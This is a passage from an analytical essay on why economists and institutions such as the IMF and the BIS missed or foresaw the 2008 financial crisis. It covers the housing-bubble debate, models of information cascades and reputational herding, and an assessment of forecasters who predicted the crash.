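Borio and White were insiders, and they had data and some support. Senior officials at the European Central Bank made a similar case, and in April 2004 the head of the IMF's capital markets department warned in a confidential exercise that low interest rates were pushing asset prices to excessive levels.

One obstacle was that the best-known part of their remedy, leaning against the wind, was controversial. A central banker with good arguments against it could feel that he had dealt with the whole warning. The BIS also could not make anyone act. It was advising the central banks that owned it to change a policy that seemed to have worked well for twenty years.

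The BIS's published warnings were also general. Peretz read its quarterly reviews from 2004 to 2007 and found little about Britain apart from concern over property prices and the scale of British banks' international links. He was told that White and some colleagues spoke more directly in private. An official who read every issue would have learned that credit booms were dangerous, but not that Northern Rock depended on funding that could disappear within a few weeks. The IMF, which did have teams for each country, rarely referred to outside work in its reports.

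By 2006 they had been warning for about four years while the world economy grew and banks reported large profits. Anyone who judged them by results alone would have trusted them less each year, even though they had described a slow build-up of debt.

National officials later told the evaluators that warnings from White and the economist Nouriel Roubini had typically gone unheeded, and admitted that the long calm had reassured them too. White was one of the ten outside advisers who commented on a draft of the evaluation, so its praise for the BIS is not entirely independent of him, though the evaluators took sole responsibility for their judgments.

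### What the IMF changed

By the time the evaluation appeared, the IMF had begun to include rich countries in its vulnerability tests and started an Early Warning Exercise on unlikely but severe risks. It made regular financial stability checks compulsory for the 25 most important financial centers, so the United States could no longer decline one, as it had between 2004 and 2007. Departments now commented on short policy notes early in a review, before the authors had settled their views. The evaluators also proposed a separate risk unit reporting to management, but staff and several directors thought it would duplicate the Early Warning Exercise.

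Creating a test is easier than making people feel safe to disagree. The IMF's *2011 Triennial Surveillance Review* (2011) found that the crisis had brought important changes in the content of surveillance, but gaps remained. The Independent Evaluation Office's newsletter, *Evaluation of Run-Up to Crisis* (2011), reported continuing concern about how the IMF followed up the office's recommendations. After Mexico's crisis, a 1995 review had already found that the IMF's culture discouraged frank discussion of risks, and a 1999 review had urged management to back staff who gave frank advice.

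A contributor to the evaluation, writing in a personal capacity for VoxEU, doubted that internal reforms would be enough. He stressed the influence of the United States, the IMF's largest shareholder, and wanted a Board that could protect staff from powerful members. The evaluators had found no open American pressure to soften reports, but staff may avoid disagreeing with a government if they expect to lose the argument.

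There is little later evidence on whether staff speak more freely. In 2016 the same office published an evaluation of the crises in Greece, Ireland and Portugal, and found that the IMF had shared a widespread belief that "Europe is different" and that money could not suddenly stop flowing between countries that used the euro. That belief dates from before the reforms, so it is further evidence of the old habit but does not show whether the reforms worked.

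## Economists, the housing boom and how agreement forms in the profession

The IMF's staff had sided with the mainstream because it seemed to have more evidence behind it. On American house prices, that evidence was less reassuring than it looked from outside. *Reasonable People Did Disagree*, a 2010 paper by Gerardi, Foote and Willen of the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Boston, reviewed what economists had written about housing during the boom, mainly from 2004 to 2006. It classed most of the writers as agnostics, who declined to judge the prices, and the rest as pessimists, who expected prices to fall, or optimists, who thought they were justified.

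### What economists wrote during the boom

All three groups accepted that prices had risen sharply. After inflation, American house prices had been roughly flat from the late 1940s to the mid-1990s. Then one leading index rose by 72% between early 1997 and early 2005. The economists disagreed about whether anything justified the rise.

Dean Baker of the Center for Economic and Policy Research, a Washington think tank, argued in 2002 that homebuyers were paying more because they expected prices to go on rising, and that the rise could not last. People can rent instead of buying, so house prices and rents should rise together in the long run. But from 1995 to 2002, prices rose by almost 30% after inflation and rents by only about 10%. The share of rental homes standing empty was the highest on record, so rents were unlikely to catch up.

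Karl Case and Robert Shiller were less sure in 2003. They found that incomes explained house prices well in most states, but not in eight volatile ones, nearly all on the coasts. They also surveyed recent buyers in four areas, and those around San Francisco expected prices to rise by an average of 15.7% a year for ten years, which would more than quadruple the price of a house. One commentator suspected that the buyers did not understand compound growth. Case and Shiller thought that some cities showed elements of a bubble.

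Paul Krugman made a different argument in his August 2005 New York Times column. He said builders in the middle of the country could meet extra demand with more houses, while zoning and crowding prevented this on the coasts. He thought only the coasts were prone to bubbles, and that their soaring prices showed they were in one. Gerardi and colleagues replied that some of the wildest price swings were in Las Vegas and Phoenix, which had plenty of land and a construction boom. But they conceded that soaring prices in such places might be even better evidence of a bubble. Krugman was right that there was a bubble, but wrong that only the coasts were prone to one.

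In 2005 Charles Himmelberg, Christopher Mayer and Todd Sinai published the optimists' most influential paper. They objected to comparing prices directly with rents, because the cost of owning a house also depends on interest rates, taxes, repairs and the price rise the owner expects. Suppose interest costs an owner 6% of the house's value each year, taxes, repairs and an allowance for risk add 4%, and he expects the price to rise by 4%. Owning then costs him 6% a year, so a house that would rent for $12,000 a year is worth $200,000. If interest falls to 4%, owning costs 4%, and the same house is worth $300,000. They estimated this cost for 46 metropolitan areas from 1980 to 2004. In most of them it had fallen below its long-run average, which seemed to explain the higher prices.

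Other optimists used different evidence. Jonathan McCarthy and Richard Peach argued in 2004 that the usual indexes counted improvements in the quality of houses as price increases. Margaret Hwang Smith and Gary Smith matched owned houses with similar rented ones in ten areas and found only one, San Mateo County in California, significantly overpriced. John Quigley argued that a large national fall was unlikely because local markets don't all rise and fall together. The bankers made the same assumption in their models of mortgage securities.

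The agnostics often found signs of overvaluation and then hesitated. Joshua Gallin, who briefed the Federal Reserve's policy committee in June 2005, found that prices had tended to grow slowly when they were high compared with rents, but wrote that "several important caveats" argued against declaring a bubble. Morris Davis, Andreas Lehnert and Robert Martin calculated that a year's rent had fallen from at least 5% of a house's price before 1995 to 3.5% in 2006. They wrote that prices might have to fall by 3% a year to bring the ratio back to 5% by mid-2012. That would have been a total fall of about 15%, but prices fell by about 30% in three years.

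This reticence was easy to misread. In 2007, Cabray Haines and Richard Rosen summarised the academic literature as a consensus that prices were "largely in line with fundamentals", though many of its authors had refused to commit themselves. Haines and Rosen noticed that studies from outside universities were more likely to report a bubble, and suspected that those studies used newer data. Academic journals publish so slowly that many of their papers at the time did not cover 2005 and 2006.

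### The dispute over the evidence

Gerardi and colleagues concluded that the research available in 2006 was "basically inconclusive". They traced economists' caution to their training, which teaches that if houses were obviously overpriced, investors would profit by betting against them and push prices down at once. An economist who says an asset is overpriced therefore faces a heavy burden of proof. Gerardi and colleagues applied this standard to John Paulson, the hedge fund manager who made a fortune betting against subprime mortgages. They wrote that his argument that prices far above trend must fall back would have earned a zero in an undergraduate finance exam.

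In the Columbia Journalism Review, Ryan Chittum passed on the financial journalist Felix Salmon's answer that hardly anyone can bet against houses. An investor can't borrow a house in Phoenix, sell it and buy it back later for less. Insurance against losses on subprime securities did not exist for most of the boom, and few investors could buy it even after Wall Street invented it. This is a strong objection to applying the theory to houses, because prices in such a market mostly reflect the views of people who want to buy. It also shows that economists demanded proof that houses were overpriced but presumed that the price was right.

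Baker (2010), in *Should We Bury Macroeconomists at Ground Zero?*, attacked the optimists' model. If the expected gain in the example rises from 4 to 6%, the house is again worth $300,000, even though interest is still 6%. Expecting prices to rise therefore justifies high prices, which is how a bubble works. This criticism was less damaging to Himmelberg, Mayer and Sinai than to some others, because they had fixed the expected gain in each city at its 25-year average, although the last of those years were boom years. Baker's more serious point was about interest rates. Nobody expected rates to stay so low, and the optimists' own formula implied that the $300,000 house would lose a third of its value if rates went back from 4 to 6%.

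Baker also answered McCarthy and Peach. If houses had become better, owners should have been spending more on improvements relative to the value of their homes, but a data series that McCarthy and Peach cited showed owners spending slightly less.

Gerardi and colleagues also wrote that the most forceful pessimists had often spoken up years before the peak and so "lost a fair amount of credibility". In Naked Capitalism's *Boston Fed's New Excuse for Missing the Housing Bubble* (2010), Yves Smith argued that this was backwards, since bubbles tend to last absurdly long and acting early would have done the most good. She is right that two more years of rising prices did little to refute a forecast without a date. But such a forecast is also hard to prove wrong. The economist Scott Sumner tried to do so in The Money Illusion's *Hindsight is 20-20 (at best)*, arguing that Baker's 2002 call was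 mistaken because American houses cost more in 2015 than in 2002, even after inflation.

The three economists replied to their critics on an Atlanta Fed blog. Krugman had reproduced a chart of soaring prices and written that the evidence "just screamed bubble". They answered that American house prices had risen by 60% after inflation between 1942 and 1947 and had stayed high. Sumner similarly noted in The Money Illusion's *What goes up . . . usually stays up* that prices in several other countries had risen as fast as in the United States and had generally fallen much less. Because these comparisons include booms that did not end in a crash, they weaken the argument based on the chart alone, but not the arguments about rents, empty apartments or buyers' expectations.

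The reply also defended the optimists as serious scholars. Mayer, for example, had studied how sellers' reluctance to accept a loss affects house prices, which suggests he didn't think markets are always rational. Yet according to the same post, he dismissed people who predicted a collapse in late 2005 as "Chicken Littles".

Gerardi, Foote and Willen denied that they were excusing the profession. They said its tools could not produce agreement about a bubble while one was under way, so policymakers should build a financial system that could survive a steep fall in prices. All three worked for the Federal Reserve, and Richard Alford, a former economist at the New York Fed, pointed out in *Fed Abandoned Its Duty in Pre-Crisis Housing Bubble Posture* (2010) that their paper in effect proposed standards for judging the Fed's conduct. But the paper's advice to prepare for a steep fall supports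 the warners more than it supports the Fed. Investors in 2006 understood that subprime loans would do badly if house prices fell. If economists could not rule out a large fall, regulators had good reason to ask whether banks could survive one, and could have done so without settling whether there was a bubble.

### Whether anyone was looking, and what insiders believed

The housing papers came from a small group of specialists. Levy, Mayer and Raviv (2022) looked at the wider profession in *Economists in the 2008 Financial Crisis*, analysing 14,270 working papers issued from 1999 to 2016 by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a network of leading American economists. The share of papers that used the word "crisis" or "crises" near the beginning fell from 10% in 1999 to 6 or 7% in 2006 and 2007, then rose to 13.8% in 2009 and 17.8% in 2011.

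Behind these totals, fields differed widely. In a summary for VoxEU, the researchers report that almost 30% of the papers from the international finance programme mentioned a crisis even before 2008. Many of these dealt with emerging economies and with "sudden stops", when foreign money abruptly leaves a country. In 2007, one of the asset pricing programme's 92 papers mentioned a crisis, as did four of the corporate finance programme's 86, although these fields were the closest to the securities that were about to fail. A topic model (the method Fligstein and colleagues used on the Federal Reserve's transcripts) sorted the texts into 500 topics. "Repo and securitization" ranked 423rd in 2008 and 40th a year later. Investment banks had depended on repo, which is overnight borrowing against securities.

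The counts measure how much economists wrote about these topics, not what they believed. A paper could discuss overpriced houses without using the word "crisis", and few economists would have studied the repo market in 2005 whatever they thought of house prices. The economists who knew most about crises were studying them in other countries, and the counts suggest that a worried official would have found little research on the dangers.

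Silence can also hide private doubts, and the people who made the securities may have known that trouble was coming but kept quiet because the pay was good. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested this by looking at how such people handled their own homes. They took 400 mid-level managers, mostly in mortgage finance, from the registration list of an industry conference in early 2006, and used public records to trace every house they had bought or sold. They did the same for two comparison groups, 400 stock analysts who did not cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not practice property law.

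The managers kept buying houses, though anyone who foresaw a crash should have sold, or at least avoided buying more. From 2004 to 2006 they were less likely than the analysts to sell a home without replacing it. In 2005 the managers made about 12 purchases of a second or more expensive home for every 100 homeowners, compared with 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers, although the gap with the lawyers could be due to chance. Over the whole decade, the managers' housing deals turned out worse than those of either group.

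The managers' pay had also risen faster than the analysts', which may explain some of the purchases. Fortune's *Even housing bears bought big homes before the crash* (2013) called the premise of the study flimsy, because people known for betting against housing had also bought mansions. A rich person who has bet heavily on a crash can afford to lose money on a house, so one person's purchase is a poor guide to what he expected. But it is hard to believe that most of 400 mid-level managers had made such bets. The researchers admit that they could not see the managers' other investments, and that the managers' homes don't show what they thought of subprime neighborhoods. Still, the study is good evidence against the idea that these managers generally expected a national collapse. Some insiders, like Richard Bowen at Citigroup, saw bad loans, but most of their colleagues apparently trusted the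 market enough to put their own money into it.

### How much economists agree

Housing was an unsettled question, but economists do agree on many others, and researchers have surveyed them repeatedly to measure how much. In 2020, Doris Geide-Stevenson and Alvaro La Parra-Pérez asked members of the American Economic Association about propositions from earlier surveys in 1990, 2000 and 2011. They found that agreement had grown on many of them, notably on using government spending and taxes to steer the economy and on policies to reduce inequality.

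One common measure of agreement is the relative entropy index, which is 0 if everybody gives the same answer and 1 if the answers are spread evenly. To calculate it, a researcher multiplies the share choosing each answer by the logarithm of that share, adds up the results, reverses the sign, and divides by the maximum possible value. Suppose 10% of economists strongly agree with a statement, 60% agree, 20% are neutral, 10% disagree and none strongly disagree. The index is 0.68, although those who agree outnumber those who disagree by seven to one. The index treats a neutral answer as just another answer, so it can't distinguish a divided profession from an undecided one.

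Two studies of the same data used different methods and reached different results. In 2013, Roger Gordon and Gordon Dahl examined the answers of 51 economists from the top seven American departments and found strong agreement, with no split between conservatives and liberals. Three years later, Tod van Gunten and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the economists did differ along a consistent ideological line, and that members of the same department or social circle tended to have similar views. Both findings can be true, because economists may agree on most questions and still divide along political lines on the rest.

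The similarity within departments matters because economics has a steep hierarchy. Marion Fourcade, Etienne Ollion and Yann Algan argued in *The Superiority of Economists* (2015) that a few leading departments have more influence over hiring and over the profession's main association than their counterparts in other social sciences, and that economists pay little attention to neighboring fields. A handful of journals largely decide who gets tenure at the best universities, so young economists have good reason to choose questions that those journals' editors consider important. The top three finance journals followed the same pattern as the NBER's finance papers, but two years later.

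This hierarchy gives a few people's judgments wide influence and makes it risky to offend them, even if it simply reflects agreement among economists about who does good work. David Card, whose research found that raising the minimum wage led to few job losses, told an interviewer in 2006 that he had then left the subject partly because "it cost me a lot of friends", some of whom thought he had betrayed economics.

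### Who said it

Javdani and Chang (2023), in *Who said or what said?*, used an experiment to test whether economists judge an argument by its author. Between October 2017 and April 2018, 2,425 economists in 19 countries rated their agreement with 15 statements on a five-point scale. The statements covered subjects such as fairness, globalisation and the methods of economics, and came mainly from prominent mainstream economists. Everyone saw the same statements in the same order, but the names attached to them varied between participants.

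Some participants saw every statement without an author, with a note explaining that this was to make sure they judged the content. For the others, a computer randomly attributed each statement to either a mainstream author or one further from the mainstream. The same sentence might appear under the name of the economist Richard Thaler or the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer. Each name came with a university and the title of a publication, to show participants what sort of scholar the person was.

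Statements attributed to mainstream names had an average agreement rating of 3.6. The average was 0.26 lower with less mainstream names, equivalent to about one person in four moving down a step on the scale, and 0.41 lower with no names. These drops were 22% and 35% of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings varied. Less mainstream names lowered agreement with 12 of the 15 statements, and removing the names lowered it for all 15. Yet 82% of the participants said people should reject a claim only on the substance of the argument.

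Economists in Javdani and Chang's experiment agreed less with a statement when it was attributed to a less mainstream author than to a mainstream one, but they agreed even less when it had no name attached. The experiment therefore partly measured respect for any established scholar, which Javdani and Chang call authority bias.

The main objection is that trusting a source can be sensible. An economist who can't check a claim about patents has good reason to trust it more if it comes from a leading patent expert. In the earlier arithmetic, the name has its own likelihood ratio. Javdani and Chang tried to separate this reasonable trust from prejudice by comparing participants with different politics. They argue that if the mainstream authors were more reliable, the names should affect everyone about equally. The less mainstream names lowered agreement by about 5% of a standard deviation among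 economists on the far left and 36% of one among those on the far right. Most of the less mainstream authors were to the left of the mainstream ones.

That comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. A conservative economist may sincerely believe, after years of reading, that Marxist economists are usually wrong, and a left-wing colleague may sincerely believe the opposite. Both would be using the author's name honestly, and the experiment can't determine which of them is right. An earlier version of the study, Javdani and Chang (2019), has a better test. Experts on a subject can judge a statement for themselves and should need the name less than other economists do, but the names affected both groups similarly. Changing or removing the name also didn't affect how confident participants said they were, although losing a useful clue should have made them less sure.

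Participants had nothing at stake, so they may also have skimmed the survey. Javdani and Chang found that people who saw mainstream names spent as long on it as those who saw a mixture, and that the results were the same for fast and slow participants. The economists' politics clearly affected how they responded to the names, so they at least read those. Still, a busy economist might skim a survey but read a policy paper carefully.

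The deception bothers some experimental economists, who fear that it makes people suspicious of later studies. It probably distorted this study little, since fewer than a dozen people wrote in to say that a statement had the wrong author, and anyone who guessed the purpose would presumably have tried to look unbiased. The sample is a bigger worry, because only about 15% of the economists invited took part. Javdani and Chang also chose complicated statements on contested subjects because they expected bias to show there. The effect may be smaller for a narrow technical claim, such as an estimate of how far house prices exceed rents.

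Not all arguments about the boom were narrow or technical. *Hoocoodanode?* (Calculated Risk, 2008) quotes the economist Arnold Kling, who in August 2006 attributed talk of a recession to "the echo chamber of left-wing macro pundits". The phrase describes the forecasters but gives no reason to think their forecast was wrong.

### Information cascades

Agreement can also mislead when nobody is biased. In 1992, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published a model of what happens when people decide one after another and can see what others chose but not why. They called the result an information cascade.

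Suppose economists take turns announcing whether house prices are sound. Each has private evidence that is right 70% of the time, and hears the earlier verdicts but not the evidence behind them. An economist who finds the case for and against exactly balanced goes by their own evidence.

The first economist has only his own evidence and follows it. If the second economist's evidence contradicts the first verdict, there is one piece of evidence on each side, and he too follows his own. Listeners can therefore work out what both of them saw. If the first two agree, the third knows of two pieces of evidence on one side and has at most one on the other, so he joins them whatever he has found. His verdict tells the fourth economist nothing new, so the fourth is in the same position and joins them too, as does everyone after him, whatever their own evidence. If the first two disagree, their evidence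 cancels out and the third is in the same position as the first.

The first two economists are both right 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both wrong 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). They disagree the other 42% of the time, and the next pair then has the same odds. A cascade starts when a pair agrees, so about 16% of cascades settle on the wrong answer (9 / (49 + 9)). After ten economists, a cascade has started about 99% of the time.

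If 101 economists voted at the same time, each on their own evidence, the majority would be wrong less than once in 10,000 votes. If they spoke in turn, each after hearing the earlier opinions, they would be wrong 16% of the time, and adding another thousand economists wouldn't help. Their unanimous verdict would contain only as much evidence as two independent opinions.

Cascades are also fragile, because a single published study can undo the agreement of hundreds of people. Suppose the first two economists call prices sound and everyone follows. Then somebody publishes a new piece of evidence, as reliable as the others, that points the other way. The next economist knows of two pieces in favor and one against. If his own evidence is also against, the two sides balance and he goes with his own, so people start using their own evidence again.

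The model in its simplest form doesn't fit the housing literature well. Economists publish their data and reasoning as well as their conclusions, and most of those who studied house prices took no position on whether there was a bubble. The model better fits the people who relied on the literature without reading it. A banker or official who heard in 2006 that several respected economists had found no bubble could not easily tell how many of them had examined the question independently.

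### Protecting a reputation

In a cascade, people believe the view they adopt. David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein showed in 1990 that people may also follow a group against their own judgment to look competent.

In a numerical example, half of all forecasters are able and half are guessing, and nobody knows which kind he is. All able forecasters see the same evidence, which is right 80% of the time, while the guessers do no better than a coin toss. Two forecasters predict whether house prices will crash, and the chance of a crash is 50%. Once the outcome is known, observers who assume both forecasts are honest can calculate the chance that the second forecaster is able.

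| | Second forecaster was right | Second forecaster was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| He agreed with the first | 65% | 46% |
| He disagreed with the first | 53% | 13% |

Being wrong alone badly damages a forecaster's reputation because able forecasters never disagree. If two forecasters disagree, at least one is guessing, and it is probably the one who turns out to be wrong. If both are wrong, the same evidence may have misled two able forecasters. A forecaster who is right alone also gains less credit than one who is right along with others.

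Suppose the first forecaster says there will be no crash, and the second has evidence that there will be. As far as the second can tell, they are equally likely to be right. If he disagrees, he can expect observers to put his chance of being able at 33% on average (halfway between 53% and 13%). If he goes along, he can expect about 55%. Even observers who realised he was copying would learn nothing about him and leave him at 50%, which is still better than 33%, so he keeps his evidence to himself.

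The result depends on the assumption that able people tend to make the same mistakes. If their mistakes were independent, people would be judged only on whether they were right, with no extra penalty for disagreeing. The assumption is plausible for economists, who learn similar models and use the same published data.

Gerardi and colleagues suggest in a footnote that some economists may have avoided predictions to protect their reputations, and that those at policy institutions may have worried about frightening the markets. Refusing to predict is even safer than agreeing, which may partly explain why so many were agnostic. The early pessimists' loss of credibility also fits this explanation, since from 2002 to 2006 they looked wrong and were nearly alone. But the economists' stated doubts about data and theory are enough to explain much of their caution, and a footnote about possible motives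 doesn't show that anyone hid their views. The managers in Cheng and colleagues' study were buying houses with their own money, so they were not just protecting their reputations.

### When agreement is good evidence

The consensus of economists is still a reasonable guide in general. Even in the cascade model, the group is right 84% of the time, compared with 70% for someone who relies only on his own evidence. A layman who rejects the consensus because he finds one article persuasive is usually making a mistake.

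Real economists also do better than the economists in the model, because they can check each other's work. Baker could test the claim about home improvements because McCarthy and Peach had named their data. Checking doesn't guarantee that anyone listens, but over the years it brings a profession closer to having many independent opinions. Gordon and Dahl found that the economists they studied agreed almost completely on questions with a large body of past research, and less where there was little. We would expect this if evidence were producing the agreement, whereas the amount of research should make little difference if fashion or deference were the only cause.

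The experiment with false names also supports this. Statements attributed to a less mainstream name still received an average rating of about 3.3, on the agreeing side of neutral. The name affected the economists' opinions, but they didn't automatically reject what an outsider appeared to have said.

Economists had few comparable American housing booms to study, disagreed about how to measure house prices, and had theories that gave them little idea of when a bubble would start or end. The specialists mostly admitted this. The mistake was to assume that because economists had not agreed there was a danger, they agreed there was none.

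## Forecasters who correctly called extreme events

In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), the business-school professors Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang found that someone who correctly predicted an extreme event may well be a worse forecaster than someone who missed it. They argued that it is often a mistake to do what journalists and governments did after 2008, when they sought out the few economists who had predicted the crisis and asked them what would happen next.

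### Why a correct call can be a bad sign

Extreme events are rare, so most apparent signs of one are false alarms. A sensible forecaster therefore changes a forecast only slightly in response to a worrying sign. Others overreact, as Fang puts it in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*. These forecasters make most of the extreme predictions, and therefore most of those that come true.

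Suppose a recession starts in one year out of ten, and a typical forecaster has a private sign that appears before 80% of recessions and 20% of ordinary years. Over 100 years, it appears before 8 recessions and 18 ordinary years. Even when it appears, the chance of a recession is only 8/26, or 31%, so a cautious forecaster who has to answer yes or no always says no. A jumpy one says yes whenever the sign appears. A gifted one has a better sign, which appears before only two ordinary years.

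| Over 100 years | Recessions called, of 10 | False alarms | Years right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Jumpy | 8 | 18 | 80 |
| Gifted | 8 | 2 | 96 |

Suppose that of 100 forecasters, 70 are cautious, 25 are jumpy and 5 are gifted. When a recession arrives, about 20 jumpy and 4 gifted forecasters will have predicted it, and these 24 become famous. They are right in 83 years out of 100 on average, compared with 90 for the cautious forecasters who missed the recession.

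Gifted and jumpy forecasters both catch 80% of recessions, so following the famous forecasters through another recession wouldn't help to find the four gifted ones. Their records in ordinary years are more useful. A gifted forecaster has an 82% chance of going nine ordinary years without a false alarm, compared with 13% for a jumpy one. Among those who called the recession and then raised no false alarms in nine ordinary years, slightly more than half are gifted.

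Whether a correct call is a good sign depends on how many forecasters are gifted and how many are jumpy. With 25 gifted forecasters and 5 jumpy ones, it would be a very good sign. We would need data to know which kind is more common among real forecasters.

### The experiments and the Wall Street Journal forecasts

Denrell and Fang ran two laboratory experiments, and the results matched their model's prediction. In *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, a Harvard Business Review interview, Denrell (2013) attributes the wild predictions in the laboratory to personality. According to the interview's summary of the research, people remembered the successful wild bets, although those who made them were on average the worst predictors.

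They also used seven of the Wall Street Journal's twice-yearly surveys, from July 2002 to July 2005, in which about 50 economists predicted figures such as interest rates and inflation. A forecast counted as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the average forecast, and it succeeded if the outcome was extreme too. If the average forecast for inflation was 2.5%, for example, anything above 3% or below 2% was extreme.

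The economists with the most successful extreme forecasts had the worst records overall. The economist with six, the most of any, missed the actual figures by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others. According to Daily Speculations, an investing blog, the correlation between economists' success with extreme forecasts and their average error was 0.53, so one accounts for a little over a quarter of the variation in the other.

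Sung Won Sohn, who ran a bank holding company, ranked first in the survey for 2005 after predicting higher inflation than the other forecasters. He had visited a jeans maker who couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans and concluded that people must have money to spend. He had finished 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous rounds.

In a scathing critique, Daily Speculations objected that the study used only three years of old data and that its measure practically guaranteed the result, because anyone who often strays far from the average will have large errors. The second objection is weaker than it sounds, because forecasters who have good reasons to stray from the average need not make large errors. The study found that these forecasters mostly lacked such reasons. But the measure is crude, because it counts a forecast 80% above the average as a success when the outcome is 25%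 above it, although the average forecast was much closer to the outcome.

The short period is a more serious problem. The United States had no recession between July 2002 and July 2005, let alone a banking crisis, so the study includes no extreme event of the kind that warnings are about. It shows that people who correctly predicted an unusual inflation figure were usually worse at predicting inflation overall. That is weaker evidence about someone who spends years studying bank debt and predicts one crash.

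Extreme forecasts may also come from a wish to be noticed rather than from jumpiness. Mitchell and Pearce studied the same panel's interest-rate and exchange-rate forecasts and found signs that independent forecasters made more radical predictions than those employed by financial institutions. Employees are safest near the consensus, as the reputation model in the previous section implies, while someone selling a newsletter needs to stand out. Denrell thought the Journal's panel had no incentive to be optimistic, but its members may still have had an incentive to be noticed. The effect was also steady in the laboratory, where nobody had a newsletter to sell, which suggests that poor judgment explains at least part of it. An exaggerated forecast misleads listeners whether or not the forecaster believes it, so the two explanations have much the same consequence for them.

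### Bezemer's list

In *No One Saw This Coming*, the economist Dirk Bezemer (2009) named twelve people who had predicted the 2008 crisis, which officials were saying nobody had foreseen. To show that these people had not just been lucky, he included only analysts who had explained how they reached their conclusion, connected a fall in property prices to a recession, made the prediction themselves in public, and given some idea of the timing. The twelve are Dean Baker, Wynne Godley, Fred Harrison, Michael Hudson, Eric Janszen, Steve Keen, Jakob Brøchner Madsen and his student Jens Kjaer Sørensen, Kurt Richebächer, Nouriel Roubini, Peter Schiff and Robert Shiller.

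Bezemer knew the objection that anyone who keeps predicting a crisis will eventually be right. He answered that lucky guessers would have little theory in common, whereas the people on his list shared an approach. They distinguished financial wealth from real assets such as factories, and they followed the growth of debt. Godley, for example, used a model in which one group's spending has to be another's income and one group's debt another's asset. If households can keep spending only by borrowing more each year, growth will falter as soon as the borrowing slows. Most official forecasters used models that left out these debts.

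This argument about economic models is more useful than a bare list of successes, but believers in a mistaken theory also share an approach. If enough schools of thought make predictions, one of them will be right by luck, along with all its members. The twelve also didn't agree very closely. Schiff and Richebächer belonged to the free-market Austrian school, while Harrison relied on an 18-year cycle in land prices. Richard Wolff, a Marxist economist who wasn't on the list, predicted a deep crisis days before Lehman Brothers failed. A journalist who talked with him discounted the warning and didn't check it with anyone because Wolff was a Marxist, according to the journalist's account on a public radio station (WBAA, 2012). Still, a Marxist and a libertarian who predict the same crash can't both be right about all its causes.

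Bezemer left out Raghuram Rajan and Claudio Borio because they had given no date, although they had explained better than most of the people he included how trouble could spread through the financial system. Yet he included Richebächer, who had written in 2001 that the housing bubble would burst "in the foreseeable future". His criteria did not cover how often an analyst had been wrong, and he selected the analysts by outcome, because the crisis had occurred.

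### What the twelve got right and wrong

Harrison came closest on the date. In 2005 he wrote that the British property market would next turn at the end of 2007 or in early 2008, and house prices began to fall in November 2007. He had also forecast in 1983 that the leading industrial economies would be in recession in 1992. Two successes are impressive, though Denrell thinks even two bold predictions that come true are more likely to be a fluke than a sign of skill.

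In April 2007, Godley and his colleagues predicted that American growth would slow almost to zero sometime in 2008, while the Congressional Budget Office expected growth to average 2.85% a year until 2010. Growth in fact turned negative. But Godley had been warning since 2000 that household debt made the boom unsustainable, and in those years he would have seemed wrong to anyone who watched only the growth figures.

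Baker, who had identified the housing bubble in 2002, sold his flat in Washington in May 2004, about 18 months before prices in the neighborhood peaked. In November 2006 he predicted that the economy would shrink by 0.7% in 2007 and lose 1.2 million jobs. It grew by about 2% that year, and the recession began in December 2007. He was right that falling house prices would cut building and spending, but his forecast was about a year early. His argument was about households and did not explain why banks would stop lending to each other.

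In 2005 Roubini forecast that house prices would fall by at least 30%, after inflation, within three years. They began to fall in the summer of 2006 and eventually fell by about that much. In 2006 he told an audience at the IMF to expect a housing bust, soaring oil prices and a severe recession, and some of them thought he was a crank. His warning was among the best, and its main fault was being a little early.

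Roubini's forecasts after the crisis began were much worse. *That guy who called the big one?* (Keohane, 2011) lists several. In October 2008 he expected hundreds of hedge funds to fail and governments to close the markets for a week or two, but the markets stayed open. In January 2009 he said oil would stay below $40 a barrel all year, and it ended the year just under $80. In March he said the S&P 500 share index would fall below 600 that year, and it finished above 1,115. Baker, who is also on Bezemer's list, wrote for his think tank, CEPR (2011), that Roubini had been wrong to claim after Lehman's failure that firms could get no credit at all.

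These misses don't refute Roubini's claims about housing, which rested on house prices and debts that anyone could check. But they do show that a forecaster can understand why a crash will happen without knowing where it will stop. Governments were rescuing banks and cutting interest rates, and studying the boom gave a forecaster no special knowledge of how well that would work.

Schiff, a stockbroker, told audiences in 2006 that the American economy was "like the Titanic" and that a real financial crisis was coming. He blamed Americans for saving too little and borrowing from foreigners, so he expected the dollar to collapse and advised investors to buy foreign shares and gold. When the crisis came, gold held its value, but frightened investors bought dollars in the second half of 2008, and foreign shares fell even further than American ones. Like the IMF's staff, Schiff had wrongly thought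 that the danger lay in the dollar. He then warned of very high inflation, but inflation stayed low throughout the 2010s and surged only in 2021, after the pandemic began. Schiff correctly predicted a crash but was wrong about much of what it would do, so an investor who took his advice could have lost a great deal of money.

Keen's case is the most awkward for Bezemer's list. Bezemer included him for a 2006 forecast that "the economy" would be in recession long before debt stopped rising, and listed him under Australia, where he taught. Australia's output shrank for only one quarter during the crisis, and the country avoided the recession that hit most rich countries. In 2008 Keen also predicted that Australian house prices would fall by as much as 40%, and he bet on it with Rory Robertson, an economist at Macquarie Bank. Prices dipped by a few per cent and then reached a new high. Keen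 lost the bet, and in April 2010 he walked more than 200 kilometres from Canberra to Mount Kosciuszko, the country's highest mountain, wearing a T-shirt that said how wrong he had been.

Keen blamed government grants to first-time buyers for propping up the market. They probably helped, but Australian houses cost far more ten years later than when he made the bet. His theory that rising private debt leads to a crash had worked for the United States but failed, for at least a decade, in the country he knew best. A reader who knows only the American success will trust the theory too much. Dropping it because of one lost bet would be just as wrong, since Borio's indicators and the red zone are also based partly on fast-growing debt, and their false alarms have been counted.

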